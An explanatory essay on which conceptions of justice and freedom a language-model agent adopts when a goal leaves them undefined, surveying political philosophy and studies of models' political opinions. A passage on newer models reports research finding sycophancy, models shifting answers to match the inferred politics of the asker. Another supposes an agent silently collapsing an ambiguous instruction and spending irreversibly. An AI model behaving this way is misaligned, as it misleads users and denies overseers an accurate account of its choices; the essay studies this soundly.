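# Which conception of justice or freedom a language-model agent adopts when its goal leaves the word undefined

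## What the words justice and freedom leave open

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next. They then tune it, in a stage called post-training, on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers or written principles. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program for running code, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps, often without anyone approving each one. People state these goals in ordinary words, some of which, including justice and freedom, have rival meanings that call for different actions. When a goal contains such a word and nobody has specified its meaning, the agent still has to act on one of the meanings or a mixture of them.

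Suppose a regional government has collected more tax than it needed, and tells an agent with access to its accounts and payment system to spend the surplus justly. The agent finds four feasible plans. It can put the money into roads and business grants that raise output (growth), pay it to households with low incomes (targeted aid), return it to taxpayers in proportion to what each paid (refund), or fund a programme of pay caps and top-ups that narrows income gaps but somewhat reduces output (levelling). The table gives the annual income, in thousands of dollars, that three groups of equal size would have under each plan. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the agent's forecasts are right, so that only the meaning of "justly" is in doubt.

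| Plan | Poor | Middle | Rich | Total | Gap between rich and poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 12 | 36 | 90 | 138 | 78 |
| Targeted aid | 20 | 31 | 65 | 116 | 45 |
| Refund | 10 | 33 | 92 | 135 | 82 |
| Levelling | 19 | 28 | 40 | 87 | 21 |

Anyone who ranks the plans by total income will put growth first and the refund a close second. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person does best, favours targeted aid, because the poor have 20 under that plan and 19 under levelling. Equality of outcome favours levelling, where the gap between rich and poor is less than half the gap under any other plan.

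The refund does not come first on any of these measures. The case for it rests on an entitlement view, which holds that people justly own whatever they got through legitimate acquisition and voluntary exchange. On that view, unneeded tax money belongs to the people who paid it, and the refund comes closest to returning it to them, though a strict defender of entitlements would have objected to much of the tax in the first place. The argument would be just as strong if the refund left the poor with 5 or with 25.

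Every group does worse under levelling than under targeted aid. Critics of equality have long objected to such outcomes, in what is known as the levelling-down objection. Someone who holds that justice requires equality can still defend choosing levelling. An essay titled *Distributive Justice* compares giving two people 2 and 1 units of benefit with giving them 3 and 0. If justice requires equality, neither division is ideally just, but the first is just in practice because it is the most equal one available. Choosing it doesn't reduce the total benefit, which is 3 either way. In the surplus case, levelling lowers total income by 29 thousand compared with targeted aid, so an agent that chose it on grounds of justice would be following a demanding form of equality.

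The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists equality, maximization, individual characteristics and free transactions among the bases on which people have proposed to distribute goods, so the disagreement among the plans' supporters is familiar. They could all accept every number in the table and still disagree. Better economic data would therefore not settle their dispute or determine what the agent should do.

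### Concept and conception

Philosophers usually describe this situation with a distinction John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) between the concept of justice and the various conceptions of it. The concept is the role that rival sets of principles share, which is to assign basic rights and duties and to settle how people divide the benefits and burdens of living together. A conception is one particular set of such principles. People with opposed conceptions can still agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, because "arbitrary" and "proper" mean little until each person interprets them by his or her own principles. A supporter of the refund thinks it arbitrary to pay one person more than another merely because she earns less, while a supporter of targeted aid thinks it arbitrary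 that someone born into a rich family should get the largest cheque. Rawls took the distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and wrote that by itself it settles no important questions.

A much older formula has the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* finds the most plausible core definition in the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, which defines justice as the constant will "to render to each his due". The formula still implies that the agent owes something to individual people, who can claim it as a right rather than as charity. It also implies that the agent must treat relevantly similar cases alike, so an agent that split the surplus by whim would be unjust on any reading.

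But "due" can mean what people may expect under existing law and custom, or what they would receive under an ideal standard such as need or equality. If the region has always returned its surpluses, taxpayers have a claim of the first kind to the refund, whatever one thinks of entitlement theories. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that justice means following the rules of conduct that allow a market to work. He thought "social justice", as an ideal standard for distribution, was as meaningless as a "moral stone". On his view, once the agent has obeyed the rules, there is no further fact about which of the four distributions is just.

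The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the distinction using instructions, which are closer to the agent's situation. In a 1972 essay on constitutional law in The New York Review of Books, he imagined telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He would have examples in mind, but he would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had never thought of. If a child later convinced him that an act he had thought fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had covered it all along. That instruction appeals to the concept of fairness. If he had told the children to decide hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics, he would have laid down a conception of fairness.

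Dworkin applied the distinction to cases such as the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments in the United States Constitution. Capital punishment was standard when the drafters wrote the clause. He argued that this would settle that the clause allows it if the drafters had laid down their own conception of cruelty. But if they had appealed to the concept, a court could obey them only by deciding for itself what is cruel. Such an appeal still sets a standard that people can fail to meet, so it doesn't let them do as they please. Adding detail would turn it into a different kind of instruction rather than repair a failed attempt at a more exact one.

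When a person gives an agent a goal, the word alone often does not show which of these two things the person was doing. The official who typed "justly" may have wanted the agent's best judgement about a moral question, or she may have had maximin in mind without thinking to spell it out. If the agent then chooses growth, it has given an answer she may disagree with in the first case and misread her in the second. Unlike in Dworkin's family, where the children can come back and argue and he is ready to be convinced, an agent that pays out the whole surplus in an afternoon leaves no time for argument.

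### When a dispute about a word is a real dispute

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that for some concepts, careful definition will not end such disagreements. People will keep disputing the proper use of these concepts, and can support their positions with respectable arguments and evidence, but no argument will settle the matter. He compared this to an imaginary championship without points, judges or fixed seasons. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call it the champions because they sincerely believe that it plays the game best.

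Gallie set out five conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. The concept is appraisive: to apply it is to credit someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts in different orders of importance without absurdity, as the supporters do with speed and direction.
4. The achievement is "open", which means that it may change with circumstances in ways that nobody can prescribe or predict.
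5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word and has some appreciation of their criteria, so that it uses the word both to attack and to defend.

Gallie then considered the objection that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers may be playing different games, so that "champions" covers two concepts that nobody would dispute once they were separated. He granted that his five conditions could not rule this out, and he added two more. The rival uses must descend from an original exemplar whose authority all the parties accept. It must also be plausible that their continuing competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement better than anything else would. For democracy, he pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, with the French Revolution as a common source of inspiration.

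Social justice fits Gallie's account less neatly than democracy does. He thought that popular usage allowed only two descriptions of it, one based on merit and fair exchange, the other on cooperation and on providing what each cooperator needs for a decent life. He did not take it through the seven conditions, as he did with democracy, and it is hard to name an exemplar that supporters of the refund and of targeted aid would both claim. So the charge of confusion is probably right about some disputes over justice. Suppose that part of the surplus came from an unlawful overcharge. Returning that part is a matter of corrective justice, which makes good a wrong between two parties, whereas distributive justice divides goods among many claimants. Once the official separates the two, a supporter of targeted aid can agree to repay the overcharge and still argue about the rest. But the rest is most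 of the money, and the two sides give different answers to the same question about it.

Other disputes about justice seem to end in agreement. Rawls treated the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination as provisional fixed points that any conception must fit, but he was much less sure about the correct distribution of wealth. He also refused to count "to each according to his threat advantage" as a conception of justice, and he thought argument could rank the remaining candidates. Dworkin, too, held that anyone who appeals to a concept assumes that one conception of it is better than another. In his later book *Justice for Hedgehogs*, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he urged philosophers to stop looking for definitions of moral words and to interpret moral concepts in light of values.

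Gallie denied that any general principle could decide between the competing uses, but he thought a good argument could give a wavering supporter sufficient reason to change sides, and that even those who did not change sides could recognise its force. The undefined goal is a problem whether or not he was right that such disputes never end, because informed people now hold different conceptions and none has won general acceptance. Even if one conception is correct, the official who typed "justly" has not said whether she accepts it.

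### The main conceptions of justice

Classifications of these views differ. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) count six: capitalism, socialism, fundamental rights, utilitarianism, communitarianism and a narrower "social justice" concerned with marginalised groups. They compare the six by which goods are owed, to whom and on what basis. Communitarians, for example, let each community's values determine what counts as a good and who has earned it, so they could not judge the surplus plans without knowing the region's traditions. The six conceptions that follow matter most for choices like the agent's.

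Utilitarianism holds that a distribution is just when it maximises total well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. Income is an imperfect measure of well-being, because an extra thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, the best plan is the one with the largest product of the three incomes. Targeted aid then narrowly beats growth, by 40,300 to 38,880, so a utilitarian chooses the same plan as a follower of maximin, but for a different reason.

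Rawls's theory has two principles. The first is that everyone must have equal basic rights and duties. The second is that social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring compensating benefits to everyone, in particular to the least advantaged. Rawls argued that people would choose these principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their class, their talents or even their idea of a good life. In his view, nobody there would accept worse prospects for some people merely to increase the group's total benefits.

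Maximin resembles Rawls's second principle but is not identical to it. In a later passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls said that the principle applies to the public system of law, not to particular transactions or the decisions of individuals and associations. An agent that gives every grant to the poorest applicant is following maximin, but whether it is also following Rawls depends on the institutions around it.

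In Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, set out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), whether a distribution is just depends on how people came to hold their goods. If they acquired the goods legitimately and exchanged them freely, the distribution is just, however unequal, and only past wrongs call for correction. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka note that Nozick disliked the term "distributive justice" because he thought it implied that one can redistribute goods without regard to how people produced them. He would have objected in the same way to an instruction that treats a tax surplus as money to be given to whoever deserves it.

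Desert theories hold that people should receive what they deserve for their effort, contribution or achievement. Aristotle said that when there are too few flutes to go round, the best players should have them. The surplus table doesn't show who worked for what, so an agent with this conception would have to find that out before it could judge what anyone deserves.

Sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough, and that inequalities among people who have enough do not matter in themselves. Harry Frankfurt gave it its best-known statement in 1987. Which plans pass depends heavily on how much counts as enough. At 15 thousand dollars, targeted aid and levelling pass and the other plans fail. At 30 thousand, levelling leaves two of the three groups short, while each of the other plans leaves one short.

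Relational equality, which Elizabeth Anderson defended in an influential 1999 essay, is chiefly about how people relate to one another. In a just society, on this view, no one is oppressed or ranked as inferior, and the division of goods matters mainly because it affects those relations. Targeted aid could therefore be unjust if applicants had to plead with contemptuous officials, even if it left the poor with more money than any other plan.

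Miller's *Two ways to think about justice* (2002) defends contextualism, the view that different principles of justice apply in different contexts, with no master principle beneath them. In his wider work, Miller argues that need is the right principle within a close community such as a family, desert within a joint enterprise such as a firm, and equality among citizens. Critics say this gives no practical guidance when the principles conflict, which Miller disputes. If Miller is right, an agent can consistently divide a staff bonus by contribution and a public fund equally.

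### The main conceptions of freedom

Modern discussion of freedom usually starts from Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Negative liberty is the absence of interference, or being able to "act unobstructed by others" (Berlin, quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). Positive liberty is self-mastery, which a person has when she directs her own life and is not controlled by ignorance, compulsion or irrational desire. Someone with a gambling addiction whom nobody stops from betting has negative liberty but may lack positive liberty. Charles Taylor later recast the distinction as freedom as opportunity, which concerns the options open to a person, and freedom as exercise, which concerns whether she actually directs her life.

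Philip Pettit and other republican theorists (named for an old tradition of political thought, not a party) hold that both ideas miss one kind of unfreedom. By the negative account, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is free for as long as the kindness lasts. Yet the master could interfere at any moment and answer to nobody, and a prudent slave will act accordingly. By Pettit's definition, as Hamilton gives it, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Freedom as non-domination is security against such power. Some interference is harmless on this view, as when a friend locks up an alcoholic's drink, for which Pettit says the alcoholic may be grateful.

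Amartya Sen's account is about capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) presents it as a reworking of positive freedom that still includes negative freedom, since a person needs both the absence of interference and the conditions that let them act on a choice. A girl who is legally free to attend school still lacks the capability to do so if the nearest one is forty miles away.

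These differences would matter if the government told its agent to spend the surplus to promote freedom. A defender of negative liberty who regards taxation as interference will favour the refund. Sen's account points towards targeted aid, or towards schools and clinics, and the ideal of self-mastery might lead to treatment for addiction. On Pettit's account, an income of 20 thousand dollars protects a poor household from domination if the household can claim it in court, but not if it depends on a caseworker's discretion. The table leaves out this distinction.

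Fourie points out that OpenAI's *AI in America*, a set of policy proposals from January 2025, is based on the concept of freedom and uses it largely in the negative sense. One example is its description of developers and users directing the company's tools as they see fit. The document does not show what OpenAI's models would do if instructed to promote freedom.

### What a default conception is

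A political goal is undefined when someone states it with a contested political word, such as "justly", without saying which conception they mean. A model's default conception is the one that best describes what the model does with such a goal. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka describe the same thing in academic research. When writers leave the meaning of justice unstated, some conception "fills the gap by default", and it may be a parochial one.

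The definition is about behaviour. If an agent keeps choosing the plan that is best for the worst-off, across many cases where the rival conceptions would choose differently, then maximin is its default conception. The model need not believe in maximin, represent it internally or be able to state it, just as an inheritance law that divides every estate equally among the children follows a rule of equality without having beliefs. The agent's explanation of its choices is further behaviour, which may or may not fit the pattern of those choices. An agent can therefore have a default conception without meeting the conditions that Dworkin and Gallie set for people. Dworkin took someone's conception of fairness to be a theory of why the standard cases are unfair, and Gallie required users of a contested concept to know that others contest it.

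A single choice is weak evidence of a default, because different conceptions of justice can favor the same option, as utilitarian and maximin reasoning both favor targeted aid. The reason for the choice may also have nothing to do with justice. Suppose the agent chose the refund because the government already had every taxpayer's bank details, while targeted aid would have required a new register. The entitlement view fits that choice, but it would fail to predict the agent's next choice, in a region with a better register of poor households, so it would not be the best description of what the agent does.

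A model may also have no stable default conception. Its choices may vary with the wording of the request or from one run to the next, or they may follow need in one setting and desert in another, as Miller would recommend. A default can also belong more to the whole system than to the model, since the operator's standing instructions and the available tools affect what the agent does. The definition doesn't imply that the agent noticed it was choosing a meaning. It may have treated "justly" as having only one sense, which Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour call ambiguity collapse, and told the official only that it had spent the surplus as she asked.

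## Comparing a model's opinions with a population's

Researchers can ask a language model the contested questions from an opinion survey and see whose answers the model's most resemble. For this purpose, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. Some of the questions concern distributive justice, such as one about how much a lack of regulation of major corporations contributes to economic inequality, with answers from "a great deal" to "not at all".

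### How OpinionQA turns answers into a score

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so researchers can learn how its answers are spread without asking the same question hundreds of times. Santurkar and colleagues gave each model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability that the next piece of text would be "A", "B" and so on. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, leaving out the option of refusing to answer, which they compared separately. For the human answers, they used the share of respondents who chose each option, applying Pew's weights to correct for over- and under-sampling. They calculated these shares for the whole panel and for each of 60 demographic groups, such as Republicans, widowed people and people with incomes under $30,000.

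They then needed a measure of distance that respects the order of the options. If every respondent says "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", and a measure that only counts mismatches would miss the difference. The Wasserstein distance captures it. Think of each option as a pile of sand whose height is its share. The distance is the least work that turns one row of piles into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the number of steps it travels. The alignment between a model and a group is then:

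alignment = average over all questions of (1 − W ÷ (N − 1))

Here W is the distance on a question and N is the number of ordered options for that question. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a question has four options, with human shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and model probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Turning the model's distribution into the human one requires moving 0.3 by three steps, from the first option to the fourth, and 0.1 by one step, from the second to the third. The distance is therefore (0.3 × 3) + (0.1 × 1) = 1.0, and the alignment is 1 − 1.0 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

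A score of 0.67 can mean quite different things. The table compares this model with three other invented ones on the same question.

| Model's behaviour | Probabilities | Distance | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverses the public's shares | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always gives the public's favourite answer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Treats all the options alike | 0.25 each | 0.5 | 0.83 |
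| Always gives the public's least favourite answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The model that gives every option the same probability, as it might if it had not understood the question, gets the best score. A model can therefore score high by spreading probability widely, even if it has no view in common with the public.

Santurkar and colleagues used the score to define three properties. Representativeness is a model's alignment with the whole panel, or with one group, when the prompt contains only the question. Steerability is its alignment with a group when the prompt also describes that group. They wrote the description as an earlier survey answer, a line of biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group, and for each question they kept the version that gave the highest alignment. Consistency is the share of topics on which the model is closest to the same group that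 it is closest to overall.

### What the first comparison found

The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are now several generations old. Four were base models, which have been pretrained on text but not post-trained. None represented the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

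The models OpenAI tuned on human demonstrations and feedback did worse than the base models. In a check that shuffled the answer options, the base models scored between 0.80 and 0.81 overall, and OpenAI's tuned models between 0.66 and 0.71. The smallest of the nine models, ada, scored highest, perhaps because it spread its probability more evenly. The next table shows how one base model and one tuned model scored with particular groups when the options were in their normal order.

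| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was nearest to moderates and people with low incomes, and the tuned model was nearest to liberals and people with high incomes. The tuned model was further from every group than the base model was, with the smallest increase for liberals, though researchers often describe this as a shift towards liberals.

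Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, whereas people in any group disagree. For instance, it gave Joe Biden a 99 per cent approval rating, higher than his rating among Democrats. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced the spread of answers in each group with the group's most common answer, the model's answers were close to those of the typical liberal or moderate. They called the result almost a caricature of those groups.

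They also listed groups that all the models represented poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and those aged 65 and over. They pointed out that, by OpenAI's published account, almost none of its feedback workers were over 65, but this doesn't explain the scores well. The base model davinci, which was trained without feedback workers, scored 0.795 with people under 30 and 0.770 with those 65 and over, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.700 and 0.698. The models' greater distance from older people seems to come mostly from the pretraining text.

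Steering had a weak effect. On 500 contentious questions, most models moved closer to whichever of 22 groups the prompt described, but by similar amounts for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. After steering, text-davinci-003 had an alignment score of 0.767 with Democrats and 0.748 with Republicans. Models were also inconsistent across topics, with consistency scores between 0.39 and 0.62. Even text-davinci-003, which was liberal on most topics, was closest to conservatives on religion.

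### What pretraining and post-training contribute

These results suggest that base models spread their answers widely because pretraining teaches them to continue text by many writers who disagree. Post-training seems to narrow that spread, and can move its centre, by rewarding particular kinds of answer. Comparing OpenAI's models does not fully isolate the effect of post-training, because text-davinci-002 and its successor were built on a different base model from davinci. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the company's base models, so post-training does not always narrow or shift the answers.

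Two versions of the same model make a better comparison. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave policy questions from a large American election survey to the base and tuned versions of three models, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They scored the answers on a scale derived from the voters' answers, on which the average strong Democrat in 2022 scored about −3.1 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored within about a point of voters who favour neither party, and Llama's scored −1.7. All three tuned versions scored about −2.75. The base models also mixed liberal and conservative positions at least as much as the median voter does, while the tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans.

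Post-training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers; in preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both steps, asking them questions such as whether to stop immigration and classifying each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the models' replies came during supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the choice of examples. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral reply on immigration rose by 0.38, most of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, neutral replies hardly increased and support for immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat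 had this effect because its replies came from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model that tended to avoid taking sides. If so, one model's habits can pass to another through training examples without any developer choosing them.

Preference optimisation with a standard dataset changed the model's stances much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The two answers in each pair usually expressed nearly the same values, so the model had little to learn from the difference. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers differed in values, the same methods did change the model's stances. So a developer could probably change a model's opinions at this step.

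Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the partisan pattern does not come mainly from pretraining. Other evidence suggests pretraining plays a larger part. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the text used to train three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios ranging from 1.7 to 1 to 6.3 to 1. The highest ratio was in the supervised fine-tuning examples for one of the models, OLMo 3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88), and most of the base models already showed this correlation.

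The two findings are compatible, because a correlation across issues reflects which positions a model supports more than others but gives little information about its average position. A base model could favour environmental protection more than strict policing, as its training text does, and still be near the centre overall. Tuning could then move the average without changing the order. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, likewise concludes that tuning is shallow and leaves the model's partisan structure intact.

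Tracing a stance to particular post-training documents is harder. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's leanings on 32 Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. But the researchers found relevant documents for only 15 of the cases in one dataset and 10 in the other, so they might have missed a real connection.

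### Opinions outside the United States

OpinionQA covers only Americans. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity differently, as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options, so the scores aren't directly comparable with OpinionQA's.

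The only model tested was one that Anthropic had tuned on human feedback and a list of written principles. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even so, when asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians surveyed chose the economy. Varying the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

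Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond could move its answers towards that country's, but it moved them too far. About 31 per cent of Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer less than 1 per cent of the time by default, and 74 per cent of the time when asked how someone from Russia would respond. When the questions were asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were not closest to those of people who speak these languages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports more success with a similar method, in which using the local language improved the match in more than 82 per cent of cases across eight models and ten countries. By default, though, those models' answers were closer to opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than in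 Myanmar or Egypt.

### Newer models

Newer models still lean towards Democrats, as those tested by Santurkar and colleagues did. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 1,540 of the Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 that divided the parties most.

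A one-line introduction reversed this. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent on the 500 most partisan questions. An introduction as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93 per cent. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models partly adapt to whoever they infer is asking, and that with no introduction they infer someone who expects a liberal answer. This matters for agents because an agent that can read an official's email has much better evidence of her politics than a single sentence provides. The experiment covered only survey answers, so it doesn't show whether an agent would spend money differently for a conservative official.

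Aldahoul and colleagues compared 41 models with 60,000 voters on 46 policy questions. All the models fell on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative one was to the left of the average woman in the survey. Averaging hid some sharp differences between issues. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing.

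Steering is also still unreliable. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a test in which models answered survey questions as hundreds of fictional people with detailed backgrounds. Greater general ability has evidently not helped these models reproduce how much people disagree. GPT-6 Sol's answers differed from the real Korean public's by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. With American characters, GPT-6 Sol gave nearly unanimous answers to three of five Pew questions, with 97 to 100 per cent on one side.

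### Objections to the method

Some critics doubt that a multiple-choice answer measures an opinion, because the layout of the question can determine the answer. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model from their comparison of base and tuned versions because its base version always chose the first option. The models they kept gave mostly the same answers in either order, and most of their 43 models gave broadly similar answers when the researchers reworded the instructions.

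Santurkar and colleagues reported that shuffling the answer options left the main trends in place. The gap between base and tuned models did persist, but some finer results did not. With the options in their normal order, text-davinci-002 was furthest from Hindus (0.728) and closest to agnostics (0.770) among religious groups. With the options shuffled, it scored 0.722 with both. A claim that a model represents one small group worse than another should be checked with shuffled options before anyone relies on it.

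Reading a model's opinions from its answer probabilities can also mislead, because the first letter a tuned model is most likely to produce may not match the answer it gives when it writes freely, according to research cited in *Survey Response Generation* (2025). The Pew results are also public, and models may have seen them in training. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) points out that memorised results would make a model look more accurate than it is, so the mismatches researchers find, if anything, understate the real ones.

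A deeper objection is that nobody has shown that a model's opinions should match a population's. If most people in a country believe that employers should favour natives over immigrants, a model that reproduces their view describes the country correctly, but the practice may still be unfair. Santurkar and colleagues accept this. They offer their scores as a way to find out how a model behaves and warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

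Matching a population does not make a model neutral either. Suppose a country divides 60 to 40 over a tax, and a model sides with the majority in 60 per cent of its conversations and with the minority in the rest. The model matches the country, yet every user gets a one-sided answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes a different standard, under which an answer is neutral if people on both sides approve of it about equally. In a study with 7,434 participants, the default answers of every model except xAI's Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Both standards show a lean in the same direction here, but correcting it would mean reproducing the public's disagreements under the first standard and writing answers that both sides can accept under the second.

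### From the nearest group to a principle

These scores are indirect evidence of a model's default conception of justice. If a model's answers on taxes and welfare are closest to those of liberal Democrats, an agent built on it is probably less likely to choose the refund in the surplus case than an agent built on a model whose answers are closest to conservatives'. Even this prediction assumes that the agent acts in line with the model's survey answers.

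The scores do not show why the agent would make its choice. A utilitarian and a follower of maximin both favour targeted aid in the surplus case, and they could also give Pew the same answers about inequality. Liberal Democrats presumably include people of both kinds, along with many who have never settled on a principle, so a model could match the whole group perfectly without our knowing which principle, if any, guides its choice.

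## Political-orientation tests and how stable their results are

Political-orientation tests, which people mostly take online out of curiosity, use a scoring rule to turn responses to a list of statements into a position such as "left-libertarian". Unlike comparisons with survey answers, they don't require a population to compare the model with. Researchers began giving these tests to chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

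### How the tests score answers

The Political Compass Test, one of the most widely used political-orientation tests, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". Fourteen are about the economy, and the others cover nationalism and world affairs, personal values, wider society, religion and sex. For each statement the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, both on scales centred at zero. One runs from economic left (negative) to right (positive), and the other from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive).

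Adding up answers loses information. A test might have two statements, "the rich are too highly taxed" and "the state should guarantee everyone a home", and count strong agreement as +2 on the first and −2 on the second. Milder answers count half as much, and disagreement reverses the sign. A respondent who strongly agrees with both statements scores 0, as does one who mildly disagrees with both. Both would count as centrists, although the first may agree with whatever it reads.

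Voting advice applications, by contrast, are websites that compare a user's answers on current policies with the parties' positions and show which party is closest. They are popular before elections in countries with many parties. Their results depend on which parties a country has.

### The early left-libertarian results

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass test to language models by February 2024. The earliest, from January 2023, tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and placed it in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the chart. The model stayed in that quarter when the researchers reworded the statements, but moved much closer to the centre when they negated them. If the answers had reflected only a political position, negation would have reversed each answer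 and left the score unchanged. A habit of agreeing with statements may therefore have contributed to the original result.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political-orientation tests to 24 chat models, with each model taking each test ten times. On the Political Compass the models averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social one, and most of the other tests also put them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the same models as centrist, so whether a model counts as left-wing can depend on the test used.

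Scores varied little between the ten runs, with a median variation of under 7 per cent for chat models. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because Rozado began and ended each prompt with wording chosen at random from a set of neutral phrases. Every run therefore contained a similar mix of wordings, and the effect of any particular wording would have largely averaged out.

On average, 11 per cent of the chat models' replies were invalid. For GPT-4 it was 33 per cent, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. Rozado asked again, up to ten times, until he got a usable answer. Five base models scored near the centre, but 42 per cent of their replies were invalid, and he called that result inconclusive. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a follow-up with three of the tests, repeated both findings and the warning about incoherent base models.

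Later questionnaires mostly show a lean in the same direction. *Large Means Left* (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, to compare open models with German parties and found that all the models leaned left, the larger ones more so. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages, and the larger of two Aya models scored further into the libertarian left than the smaller. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had clearly changed as politics in Washington shifted.

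### When nobody forces a choice

Ten of the 12 studies in Röttger and colleagues' review used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four options. To test the effect of this pressure, they gave the statements to ten models without it. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and even the model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that chose no option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 6 were refusals to give any answer.

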